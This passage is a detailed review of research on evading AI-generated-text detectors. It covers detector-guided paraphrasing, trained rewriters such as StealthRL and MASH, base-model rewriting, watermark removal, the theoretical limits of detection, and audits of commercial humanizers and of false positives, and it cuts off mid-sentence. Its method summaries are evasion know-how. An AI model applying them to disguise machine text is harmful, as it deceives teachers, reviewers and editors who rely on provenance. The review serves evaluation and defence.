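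Davalos and Zhang recommend that schools tell students what the software records, let them see the same timeline as their teachers, and measure false-positive rates for different groups before using the software. Such measurements are hard to find for people who dictate or use other assistive software. Without them, a school can't reliably tell how often it would wrongly suspect these students.

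## Rewriting programs steered by a detector

A table of look-alike letters or a list of common misspellings alters every text in the same way, whether or not the changes help. A program can instead try several wordings, have a detector score each one and keep the one scored as most human. Suppose a detector gives "Public libraries play a vital role in modern communities" a score of 0.97, where 1 means AI-written. It might give 0.80 to "Public libraries matter a great deal to modern communities" and 0.35 to "Most towns would miss their library". The program would keep the last version, although its claim is slightly different.

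Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of detector-steered rewriting in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They used a small paraphrasing model to reword passages written by GPT-2. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier caught all of the originals and about 92% of the paraphrases. When they made ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one that scored as most human, the classifier caught 80%.

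Later programs use the scores sooner, either while choosing each word or while training the rewriting model.

### Choosing each word with a detector's help

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had the open model Llama 3 reword AI-written texts. At each step, the model generates a list of likely next tokens. A detector scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the program keeps the candidate it rates most human-like. Choosing only from the model's likely tokens helps keep the text fluent, and the method requires no retraining.

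The table gives the results when OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier guided word choice. "Caught" means the share of AI texts flagged at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC: original | Plain paraphrase | Guided | Caught: original | Plain paraphrase | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, larger (the guide) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 18% | 12% | 0% |
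| MAGE | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 77% | 62% | 14% |
| RADAR | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 32% | 33% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 17% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Kirchenbauer watermark | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Unigram watermark | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 100% | 61% | 29% |

MAGE and RADAR are trained classifiers, and GLTR uses the ranks of the words. The program consulted only one detector, but all eight detectors caught fewer texts, and the share caught fell by 88% on average.

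Some of these falls are less impressive than the average suggests, because several detectors did badly to begin with. The detection rate of RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing, fell by almost two-thirds, but only from 12% to 4%. RADAR's AUROC was the same for the guided rewrites as for the originals.

The guiding detector's AUROC was 0.15, meaning that it rated a random rewrite as more human than a random human text about 85% of the time. If the rewrites really resembled human writing, the detector would rank the two about level, for an AUROC near 0.5. This is a problem for Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that the method transfers because good detectors all converge on the same picture of human writing.

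*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) suggests a better explanation. It found that AI texts are close together (a distance of 0.30 within the group), human texts are more spread out (0.47), and the two groups are far apart (1.60). To evade a detector, a rewriter may only need to make a text unlike typical AI writing, and the result could be unlike most human writing too. Wolff and Wolff reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2 detectors in 2020, when texts full of homoglyphs passed as human.

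The guided rewrites are slightly worse than plain paraphrases. GPT-4o rated them 4.48 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.75 for the paraphrases. Cheng and colleagues consider the difference statistically insignificant, but it is probably real, given its size, the spread of scores they report, and the sample of at least 100 texts of each kind.

GPT-4o also seems to have scored leniently. It gave a 5 to a guided version that changed the original's claim. In the original, an upgrade to a cable-internet standard is "only available for initial support", while in the guided version, upgrades are available only through limited channels.

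### When plain paraphrasing backfires

Paraphrasing AI-written text without guidance from a detector can make it easier to detect. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, plain paraphrasing raised the AUROC of five of the six detectors that don't read watermarks, and Fast-DetectGPT's rose the most.

The likely reason is that a better model did the rewriting. The originals were written by older models and had an average perplexity of 14.9, almost the same as the human texts' 15.0. Paraphrasing lowered it to 9.3, which is more typical of AI text, while guided rewriting left it at 14.3.

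A higher AUROC didn't always mean that a detector caught more texts at a strict threshold. GLTR had a higher AUROC on the paraphrases than on the originals, but at that threshold it caught 5% of the paraphrases and 17% of the originals. According to the paper's abstract, paraphrasing raised Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate by 15%, but the results table shows a rise from 32.3% to 32.6%.

Other detectors lose accuracy when a model rewords the text. *ARB* (2026) cites an experiment by Mady and colleagues in which classifiers identified ChatGPT's answers almost perfectly, but lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on translated, summarised or paraphrased versions. The two results are compatible because a classifier that recognises one model's wording almost perfectly can hardly improve when the wording changes, while a detector that often misses an old model's text may catch more of it after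 a newer model paraphrases it.

### Training the rewriter

Word-by-word guidance is slow because the detector has to score every candidate, while a trained rewriter needs the detector only during training. *AuthorMist* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This suits the task because nobody has to supply a correct answer or see inside the detector. A penalty for straying too far from the original model helps keep the text readable.

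In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a small model to rewrite AI text so that it evades two detectors, OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier and Fast-DetectGPT. They rewarded the model for both evasion and keeping the meaning, but gave evasion much more weight. They then tested it on 14,656 AI texts, using those two detectors and two that had no part in the training, Binoculars and MAGE. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detectors caught an average of 2.4% of the rewrites. Binoculars caught 0.2%, and MAGE caught 8.9%.

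Ranganath and Ramesh describe this as a 97.6% success rate, but that counts every text the detectors missed, including those they would have missed anyway. When Cheng and colleagues tested the RoBERTa classifier on texts from the same collection, it missed 84% before any rewriting. Ranganath and Ramesh also ran Binoculars on two GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller than the ones it normally uses. The fall in average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.43 is better evidence that the training worked.

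### MASH and hidden detectors

A commercial detector usually shows its customers a score or a verdict and nothing about how it works. Gu, Li and Hu (2026), in *MASH*, treat evading such a detector as a problem of style, like turning a formal letter into a casual one. The method has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites human texts in its own style. This gives pairs of texts with roughly the same content, one human and one AI-written.
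2. A small model learns to turn the AI version of each pair back into the human original.
3. The detector checks the small model's attempts. Further training teaches the model to prefer the human originals to the attempts that the detector flagged.
4. A larger model polishes the finished text sentence by sentence. The program keeps each change only if the detector still labels the text human.

Gu and colleagues report that, on average, 92% of the rewritten texts passed as human. They tested three open detectors and two commercial ones, Scribbr and Writer, on 100 AI texts of each of six kinds.

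The commercial detector Scribbr missed about 89% of the rewrites, but it had already missed about 56% of the unaltered AI texts. On news articles it missed 64% of the unaltered texts and 59% of the rewrites, so rewriting seems not to have helped there. The results for Writer, another commercial detector, are stronger evidence that rewriting helps evade detection, because the share it missed rose from about 22% to 88%.

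Science texts evaded the commercial detectors most often, with 99% or 100% passing. They also changed the most, scoring 0.78 for similarity to the originals on BERTScore, an automatic measure of shared meaning, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other kinds of text.

MASH transfers less reliably than Cheng and colleagues' guided method. A rewriter trained against a RoBERTa classifier also got past Binoculars, but one trained against Binoculars didn't get past the classifiers. When Gu and colleagues trained and tested on different kinds of text, the success rate fell almost to zero in cases involving news.

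After Gu and colleagues retrained a RoBERTa classifier on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 MASH rewrites, almost no rewrites passed, except in the humanities, where 12% did. But the classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Student essays, where accuracy fell from 99.7% to 30.6%, account for more than half of that average. Accuracy on news didn't change.

The retraining set apparently contained no ordinary AI text, so the classifier may have partly lost its ability to recognise it. A developer could include both kinds of AI text. Masrour and colleagues have also proposed a detector built to withstand humanised text.

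### Rewriting with a base model

Some models produce text that passes as human without being steered by a detector. A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text and hasn't yet been trained to be a helpful chatbot. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave the base and chatbot versions of Llama 3 the first sentence of a human text and had them continue it. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's text a 96.7% probability of being human, compared with 30.3% for the chatbot's. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%.

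Xu and colleagues lightly trained base models to rewrite text, using the same kind of matched pairs as in MASH but no detector. They applied the rewriter up to ten times in a row. Text tended to look more human with each round, while its meaning drifted further from the original. On GPTZero and Pangram, this gave a better balance between evading detection and preserving meaning than the other methods they tested, including Ranganath and Ramesh's rewriter.

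The drift can start in the first round. One original describes police officers who built a sandcastle "crime scene" during a training exercise. The first rewrite's account of the exercise adds that they belonged to a rural crime unit. GPTZero still gave this version only an 8.2% probability of being human-written, and Pangram gave it 0%.

If Xu and colleagues are right, commercial detectors mainly recognise the patterns that models acquire when companies train them as chatbots. A program that removes those patterns can evade such a detector without querying it.

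### Evasion, quality and computing cost

*TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of evading detection on 13 detectors, using six datasets with text from 11 language models. It also measured the quality of the resulting text and the time and memory each method needed. The table shows some of the results for student essays. Average log probability is the simple statistical score, and similarity compares the meaning of the text before and after the changes, with 1 meaning identical.

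| Method | AUROC: average log probability | AUROC: RADAR | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.91 | 0.95 | 16.8 | – |
| Request to a chatbot | 0.94 | 0.98 | 16.6 | 0.88 |
| One round of Dipper, a paraphrasing model | 0.83 | 0.91 | 33.7 | 0.87 |
| Five rounds of Dipper | 0.47 | 0.96 | 58.2 | 0.52 |
| Words mixed from several models | 0.51 | 0.95 | 36.1 | 0.66 |
| Word swaps chosen with a model's help (RAFT) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 27.5 | 0.98 |
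| Synonyms guided by a matched detector (HMGC) | 0.19 | 0.93 | 62.5 | 0.87 |
| Synonyms guided by a mismatched detector | 0.90 | 0.95 | 22.8 | 0.99 |

No method combined strong evasion, good text quality and modest computing needs. Asking a chatbot for a rewrite preserved the text but made it slightly easier to detect. Repeated paraphrasing got past the statistical score but changed the meaning badly and took about five times as long as one round. RAFT kept the meaning almost intact but was by far the slowest. All the methods needed roughly 40 gigabytes of graphics memory or more when the researchers ran the models themselves, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

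The trade-off between evasion and quality comes partly from how they are measured. Zheng and colleagues treat a rise in perplexity as a loss of fluency, but higher perplexity is also what gets a text past a detector based on log probability, so a method that evades such a detector will almost automatically score poorly on fluency. The similarity figures are better evidence, and they show a less consistent trade-off. Guided synonyms evaded detection far better than one round of Dipper did, with about the same similarity.

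The last two rows show how much a guided method can depend on its guiding detector. In the matched case, the detector was trained on the same kind of essays. In the mismatched case, it was trained on academic texts, and the attack had almost no effect. Cheng and colleagues found that their method worked with any of four guiding detectors, but they used ready-made detectors, and their program reworded whole texts instead of swapping single words.

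### What rewriting does to watermarks

How much of a watermark survives paraphrasing depends partly on the length of the text. Suppose every token in a text was green under the strict rule of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. A rewrite keeps a share r of those tokens along with the token before each, and the rest are green half the time by chance. With T tokens, the test statistic becomes

z = r√T

If r is 20%, z is 3.5 for a text of 300 tokens and 6.9 for one of 1,200. The same rewrite can therefore hide the watermark in a short text but leave it detectable in a long one.

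Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, the watermark detector identified 99.8% of the originals, 80.7% after one round of paraphrasing with Dipper, and 54.6% after one round with Llama 2. Five rounds reduced the detection rate to below 20%. For passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did no better than guessing after repeated paraphrasing.

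Paid raters judged the paraphrases of 20 passages. They gave 70% of Dipper's versions a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content, although a 4 allowed small factual differences. Zheng and colleagues reported similarity scores between 0.42 and 0.61, depending on the dataset, after five rounds of Dipper, which suggests more damage to the content.

Rewording alone weakened both watermarks that Cheng and colleagues tested more than adding the detector's guidance did. This makes sense because the guiding detector had no access to the watermarks' secret patterns. The Unigram watermark survived better than the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, probably because Unigram uses one green list throughout, so a word kept in the rewrite stays green even if the word before it changes.

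A company can also store everything its model writes and search the archive for close matches to a suspect text. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this search still caught nearly all texts after one round of paraphrasing, but fewer than about 60% after five. An archive also raises privacy concerns. And a dishonest teacher could frame a student by asking the chatbot to paraphrase the student's essay, which would put a near-copy in the archive.

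### The argument that detection must fail

Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how well any detector could work. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is the largest difference, for any property a passage might have, between the share of AI passages and the share of human passages that have it. If 30% of AI passages and 10% of human passages contain a stock phrase, TV is at least 0.2. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

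"The detector flags this text" is also an event, so the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by TV at most. Working out the largest possible area under a curve with that limit gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector could then catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

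The formula holds for any two distributions of text. The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues say this is hard to verify, but they offer two pieces of evidence. In an artificial language simple enough for an exact calculation, larger models came closer to the original. Text from larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to human web text, but the researchers sorted all tokens into just five groups to make the estimate manageable. This grouping hides most differences between texts, so the real distance could be much larger.

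*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the argument and describes the goal of training a language model as making its text more like human text. That is a fair description of base models, but companies then train their chatbots to be helpful, and the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that this makes the text less like human writing. A more capable chatbot therefore isn't necessarily harder to detect.

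### The reply from larger samples

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the formula but apply it to collections of text. Two sources that are hard to distinguish from a single passage become easy to distinguish when comparing many passages, because small differences add up.

Suppose human and AI passages differ only in how often they contain one phrase, which appears in 40% of the human passages and 60% of the AI ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and a single passage is weak evidence of who wrote it. In 25 independent passages from the same source, the phrase appears in about 10 if a person wrote them and about 15 if a model did, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Counting the passages that contain it gives an AUROC of about 0.93. With 100 passages, the AUROC is above 0.99.

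In general, the number of independent samples needed for an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. Detection becomes impossible only if the distance is exactly zero, which Chakraborty and colleagues think is unlikely because people write in such varied ways.

Their experimental results went in the direction the theory predicts. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. Longer texts also helped ready-made detectors, whose AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still worked better on longer texts than on shorter ones.

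Another of their results is less convincing. The estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 to 0.97 when they compared six-word sequences instead of single words. But they had only 500 passages of each kind from each dataset, and most six-word sequences occur once in a sample of that size, so two sets of human passages would probably also look very different by this measure.

### What the dispute leaves open

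The two results are mathematically compatible, since the original formula also applies to a long text or a collection if TV is measured between whole texts or collections. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls the first conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out text length and the number of samples. In practice, detectability depends heavily on how many samples an investigator can get.

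Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a social media account, which may have hundreds of posts, but a teacher often has only one essay. Its sentences share a subject and an author, so 25 of them provide less evidence than 25 independent passages would. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for dependent samples, which shows that stronger dependence requires more samples. Both theorems also assume that every sample comes from the same source, but a student may write one paragraph and generate the next.

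The best possible detector would also need the probability that a human would write a given text and the probability that an AI would. Nobody knows the first, and a rewriting program changes the second. The reply therefore shows that a good detector exists in principle, but not how to build one.

Published detection results put a lower bound on the actual distance, since rearranging the formula shows that TV must be at least 1 − √(2 − 2 × AUROC). Tang and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.98 on one collection of unedited text, which implies a distance of at least 0.8. On Cheng and colleagues' guided rewrites, the guiding detector's AUROC was 0.147. Reversing its scores would give 0.853, which implies a distance of at least 0.46.

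By this estimate, the program evaded the detector without making the text statistically match human writing. The remaining difference would still be hard to exploit. A detector with reversed scores would miss ordinary AI text, and someone could train the next rewriter against any detector designed to catch both ordinary and rewritten AI text.

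## What detectors still catch

Most people who want to disguise AI text probably paste it into a commercial humanizer rather than train their own rewriting model, so tests of those products are a better guide to what a teacher or editor will face.

Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and built a detector meant to withstand them. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, compared Pangram with two commercial rivals and an open classifier in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on peer reviews. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) assembled a large collection of humanized texts and proposed a new detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, from the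 University of Notre Dame, tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts.

The table gives the main results. The last column shows how often each detector wrongly flagged ordinary human texts.

| Study | Detector | Humanizer | Texts | Humanized AI text flagged | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | GPTZero | The better tools among the 19 | Student essays (apparently 1,500 of each kind) | 35% | 1.5% |
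| | Binoculars | Same | Same | 30% | 5.4% |
| | Their own, trained on humanized text | Same | Same | 97% | 3.4% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram, as of August 2025 | StealthGPT | 1,992 passages in six genres | Most | About 0% |
| Saha, Juneja and colleagues | Pangram 3.0 | Undetectable AI | 2,000 humanized peer reviews | 93% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | Same | Same | 87% | 1% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | Same | Same | 0% | 0.2% |
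| Bao, Rong and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | Three commercial tools, two chatbot prompts, human editors | 16,000 texts in four genres | 31% | 1% |
| | Triospect | Same | Same | 44% | 1% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | Pangram 3.2 | Undetectable AI, version 11 | 642 research abstracts | 2–3% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | Same | Same | 4% | 0% |

### Open detectors

Humanizers usually defeat the open detectors that score token probabilities. Saha, Juneja and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged none of a separate set of human reviews. At those thresholds, Fast-DetectGPT flagged every plain AI review written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, and average log probability flagged 97%. After Undetectable AI rewrote the reviews, these two detectors and Binoculars classified all of them as human.

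The strict threshold partly explains the zeros, because a modest shift in the scores can push every text below it. Bao, Rong and colleagues instead used AUROC, which measures detection across all thresholds. Humanizing the text lowered it from 0.913 to 0.627 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.916 to 0.629 for Binoculars, but the scores still contained a little information about authorship.

Those averages may understate how badly the open detectors do against commercial humanizers. Only 765 of the roughly 4,000 humanized texts came from these tools, and about three-quarters came from prompting a chatbot to vary its style or imitate a reference text. Fast-DetectGPT often failed on the commercial humanizers' output.

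Fast-DetectGPT did much better on 250 texts that human editors had altered. It recognised them with high accuracy even though the editors had swapped synonyms, changed the syntax and reordered sentences until more than half of each text was different. The result may not apply to other kinds of hand editing, because all five editors were native speakers of Chinese and were trying to keep the text fluent rather than plant errors.

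Triospect, the detector that Bao, Rong and colleagues propose, relies on the idea that a humanizer changes a text's wording more than its content. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model simplifies the text, which keeps the ideas but removes much of the wording.
2. The same model writes another version that keeps the style but changes the subject. For example, a story about returning a lost puppy becomes one about a kitten.
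3. Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both new versions.
4. The program compares the three scores with those typical of human and AI texts.

This raised the AUROC on humanized texts from 0.627 to 0.850. Nearly all the benefit comes from the simplified version. On a mixture of ordinary and humanized texts, leaving out the version with a new subject lowered the AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.898. This is a little surprising, because a language model writes the simplified version whether a person or a machine wrote the original. The choice and order of ideas may differ between human and AI texts, or the simplified versions may keep more of the original wording than intended.

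At a 1% false-positive rate, Triospect still missed 56% of the humanized texts. Raidar, an older method that measures how much a model changes a text when rewriting it, had a higher AUROC on them (0.911) but caught slightly fewer at the same false-positive rate. It also took about nine times as long per text.

### Commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's miss rate stayed low when StealthGPT rewrote the AI passages, but GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable. They also proposed comparing detectors by a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate an organisation will accept. Only Pangram could meet a 0.5% cap and still detect AI text accurately.

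To apply a cap, Jabarian and Imas adjusted each detector's threshold using passages whose authorship they knew. A school doing the same would need essays by its own students that it was sure were human-written. According to The Decoder, the two researchers call their results a snapshot and recommend regular audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

In the peer-review study, the share of humanized AI reviews that can be caught depends on which uses of AI a conference bans. Pangram and GPTZero label each text as AI, Mixed or Human. Pangram labelled 44.6% of the humanized AI reviews as AI and 48.2% as Mixed. Under a full ban on AI, both labels are evidence of a violation, which brings the total flagged to 92.8%. Many conferences, however, let reviewers use a chatbot to polish their wording. Their organisers could act only on the AI label, so they would miss more than half of the humanized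 reviews.

A full ban is hard to enforce too. Saha, Juneja and colleagues also had chatbots polish human-written reviews, and Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished versions as Human, so it would miss most of the light AI use that the ban forbids.

GPTZero labelled 86.7% of the humanized AI reviews as AI, almost twice Pangram's share. But it also flagged 65.6% of the human reviews that a chatbot had polished and Undetectable AI had then rewritten, up from 3.0% before humanizing. A reviewer who humanized a polished draft to avoid suspicion would therefore be about 22 times more likely to be flagged. GPTZero may have been responding to traces of the humanizer, which are much the same whoever wrote the draft. Pangram's rate on these reviews rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

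The Notre Dame researchers used the same brand of humanizer and got nearly the opposite result. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each abstract, one edited without access to the article, one edited with access, and one newly written from the article alone. Before humanizing, Pangram caught 97% of the new abstracts, and GPTZero about 85%. After humanizing, neither detector caught more than 4% of the three versions combined.

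They also humanized the original abstracts. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 3.3% of the humanized originals and 3.4% of the humanized AI rewrites, so at that threshold its flags no longer distinguished the two groups.

### Why the results conflict

The detector's age can't by itself explain why Pangram flagged far less humanized text in the Notre Dame study than in the peer-review study. The Notre Dame study used version 3.2, which was already out of date. *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) announced it on 27 February, and version 3.3 replaced it in May, three months before the study appeared. But the peer-review study used version 3.0, which is older still.

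Upgrading might not have helped much either. Pangram (2026) states that version 3.3 catches twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2. If that improvement had applied to the Notre Dame abstracts, the detection rate would have risen from about 3% to about 7%.

The claim also implies that version 3.2 missed at least half of the humanized texts in Pangram's own evaluation, since a catch rate above 50% can't double. In about August 2025, the company had reported catching more than 90% of the output of every notable humanizer it tested, including 90.3% for Undetectable AI. Either the humanizers had improved in the meantime or the later evaluation was harder, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how the product performed in early 2026.

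A change in the humanizer seems the most likely main cause of the Notre Dame result, since Pangram and GPTZero both failed on text that they had mostly caught before. Masrour and colleagues' 2025 audit placed Undetectable AI in the lowest of three quality tiers and described its output as elementary-school writing with added typos. Version 11 may be a very different program. The Notre Dame researchers did not check whether version 11 preserved the abstracts' scientific meaning, so it might have evaded the detectors while badly damaging the content.

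Several other differences could have contributed:

- **Length.** The humanized texts in the Notre Dame study averaged 229 words, while the peer reviews were around 350. Chicago Booth, describing Jabarian and Imas's work, reports that the commercial detectors lost accuracy below 50 words. Length is unlikely to be the main cause here, because Pangram had no trouble with new AI abstracts before humanizing.
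- **Source model and subject.** The humanized reviews came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the abstracts from a newer Gemini model. In a June 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, Pangram 3.3.2 missed 16 of 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author's style, compared with 4 of 33 for Claude and 5 of 33 for GPT-5.5. Gemini's scientific prose may be unusually hard for Pangram.
- **Threshold.** The Notre Dame researchers flagged texts with a score of at least 0.5. Pangram's average score on the humanized recent abstracts was at most 0.04, so no more than 20% of them could have scored above 0.2. A moderately lower threshold would not have closed the gap.

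The studies also got different results for honest use of AI. Pangram labelled about 3% of the polished peer reviews as AI, but 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after Gemini had edited them. The difference is probably due mostly to the instructions. Saha, Juneja and colleagues told the chatbots to preserve the content and structure, and discarded any review that had grown by more than a quarter. When they tried looser instructions, the chatbots sometimes added new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews as AI. The Notre Dame team asked for a rewrite that sounded better and more human-like.

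The same detector can give conflicting results on the same words. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes a passage of about 300 words that Pangram rated as entirely AI-written, although it rated the whole 5,000-word essay containing the passage as entirely human. When deBoer, who writes without AI, split the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too.

Nobody seems to have tested several versions of a detector on the same texts from several versions of a humanizer, though doing so would settle most of these questions. The University of Kentucky advises its teachers that a detector's accuracy can change in much less than a semester. A test from the previous autumn may therefore have used versions of the detector and humanizer that no longer exist.

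### How missed texts affect the remaining flags

Humanizers also make the remaining flags less trustworthy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. If humanizing lowers the detector's true-positive rate from 95% to 60%, the share of flagged essays that are AI-written falls from about 91% (95 of 104) to 87% (60 of 69).

| | Before humanizing | After humanizing |
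|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Human essays flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 13% |
| AI essays missed | 5 | 40 |

The detector flags the same nine honest students in both cases, but they make up a larger share of those flagged when many of the dishonest students evade detection.

The share of wrong flags depends even more on how many essays are AI-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 were, and their writers had humanized them all, the detector would correctly flag 12 essays and wrongly flag about 10.

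Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) describes a memo from Washington State University, which cancelled its AI-detection contract in February. The memo estimates that the detector wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of the nearly 150,000 assignments it checked in one term. That estimate assumes a 1% false-positive rate and treats practically every assignment as human-written. The memo also reports that a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector was the only evidence.

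*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that a detector's score can't show that misconduct is more likely than not, the usual standard in such cases. In the illustration, a flag is correct 87% of the time even after humanizing. That would seem to meet the standard, but only if a school knew how many of its students use AI and how often the detector errs on their writing, which it rarely does. The article also objects to confirming a flag with a second detector, because the second result isn't independent. The deBoer case gives some reason for caution here, since an unusual passage could mislead two detectors trained on similar examples.

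### Retraining on humanized text

Detector companies can add humanized text to their training data, and Masrour and colleagues' experiment with DAMAGE shows both the benefit and the drawback. They rated eight of the 19 humanizing tools good, four average and seven poor. The worst inserted invented citations, rows of question marks and unreadable sentences. When GPT-4o compared original texts with their humanized versions, it picked the humanized version as more fluent 26% of the time for the good tools and 3% for the poor ones.

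Masrour and colleagues then ran both human and AI-written documents through the good tools and added the results to a detector's training data. They labelled humanized human documents as human. This discourages the detector from using traces of a humanizer as evidence of AI, so it has to rely on differences between human and AI writing that survive the rewriting. Humanized text made up only 0.68% of the training set, but they trained the detector on each example many times.

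The next table compares this detector with an otherwise similar one that had seen no humanized text.

| Training data | Humanized AI essays caught, default threshold | Human essays flagged, default threshold | Humanized AI essays caught, 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without humanized text | 73.1% | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| With humanized text | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |

Retraining seems to improve detection greatly at the default threshold, but it also raises false positives more than tenfold. When the thresholds are set so that both detectors flag 5% of human essays, retraining improves detection by less than three percentage points. Lowering the old detector's threshold could therefore have produced much of the improvement seen at the default.

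Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and humanized. At the default thresholds, the detector trained without humanized text would catch 73 of them and wrongly flag about 2 human essays. The retrained detector would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 31, so nearly a quarter of its flags would be wrong. A school that is concerned about false accusations might well prefer the first detector.

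Adding the poor humanizers' output to the training data raised the false-positive rate to 6%, possibly because that output resembles bad human writing. Masrour and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Unlike the classifier that Gu and colleagues retrained on MASH rewrites, the retrained detector still recognised ordinary AI text, catching 100% of it.

Masrour and colleagues also attacked their own detector. They took humanized texts that it had missed and trained GPT-4o to rewrite in the same way. The detector still caught 93.2% of the results at its default threshold. This is encouraging, but the attack was fairly mild because GPT-4o, unlike Cheng and colleagues' program, could not use the detector to choose words as it wrote.

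A watermark would have been a poor substitute in these conditions. Masrour and colleagues used SynthID to watermark 200-token texts from a small Google model, then paraphrased them with Dipper. At a 1% false-positive rate, the watermark detector recognised 66.5% of the texts before paraphrasing and 1.5% after, barely more than the 1% expected by chance.

Turnitin added detection of humanized text in August 2025. None of the five audits included Turnitin, and there seem to be no published outside tests of the feature. The company's published false-positive rate of 0.51% comes from an earlier version of the detector. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the new feature has raised that rate through a side effect like the one in DAMAGE.

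### False positives and non-native writers

The best-known evidence against AI-text detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who tested several detectors on 91 essays by non-native writers of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays, but they were almost perfect on essays by native writers. Learners tend to use common words and simple constructions, which give their essays a low perplexity.

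Another 2023 study, by Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues, tested 14 detection tools. None reached 80% accuracy, and false-positive rates were as high as 50%. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) still uses both results to argue that detection is unreliable and discriminates against non-native writers. These results are good evidence about 2023 detectors, but Jabarian and Imas consider the older independent tests out of date because they examined tools with antiquated methods.

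More recent tests have found very few false positives on ordinary human prose. Epoch AI ran three detectors on 495 pre-ChatGPT passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. A university instructor reports in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* that Pangram rated all 278 student responses in a pre-ChatGPT sample as human.

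Even with no errors on 495 independent passages, the true false-positive rate could be about 0.6%. Epoch AI's passages were not fully independent, because each author supplied five. Old texts may also make a detector look more accurate than it is if it saw them in training. Saha, Juneja and colleagues raise this possibility about their own human reviews, which have been public for years.

In the Notre Dame study, Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. The researchers take this as a warning that detectors may be less reliable outside the sciences. But neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any theology or political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which suggests that some of the recent authors had used AI. The false positive rate for the newer abstracts can't be measured without knowing how they were written.

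For non-native writers, some of the most useful recent figures come from Masrour and colleagues. About 39% of the human essays in their test collection are by learners of English. They don't report a separate false-positive rate for these essays, but the overall rates set a rough upper limit. If the tested sample had the same mix and every wrongly flagged essay was a learner's, the rate for learners would be:

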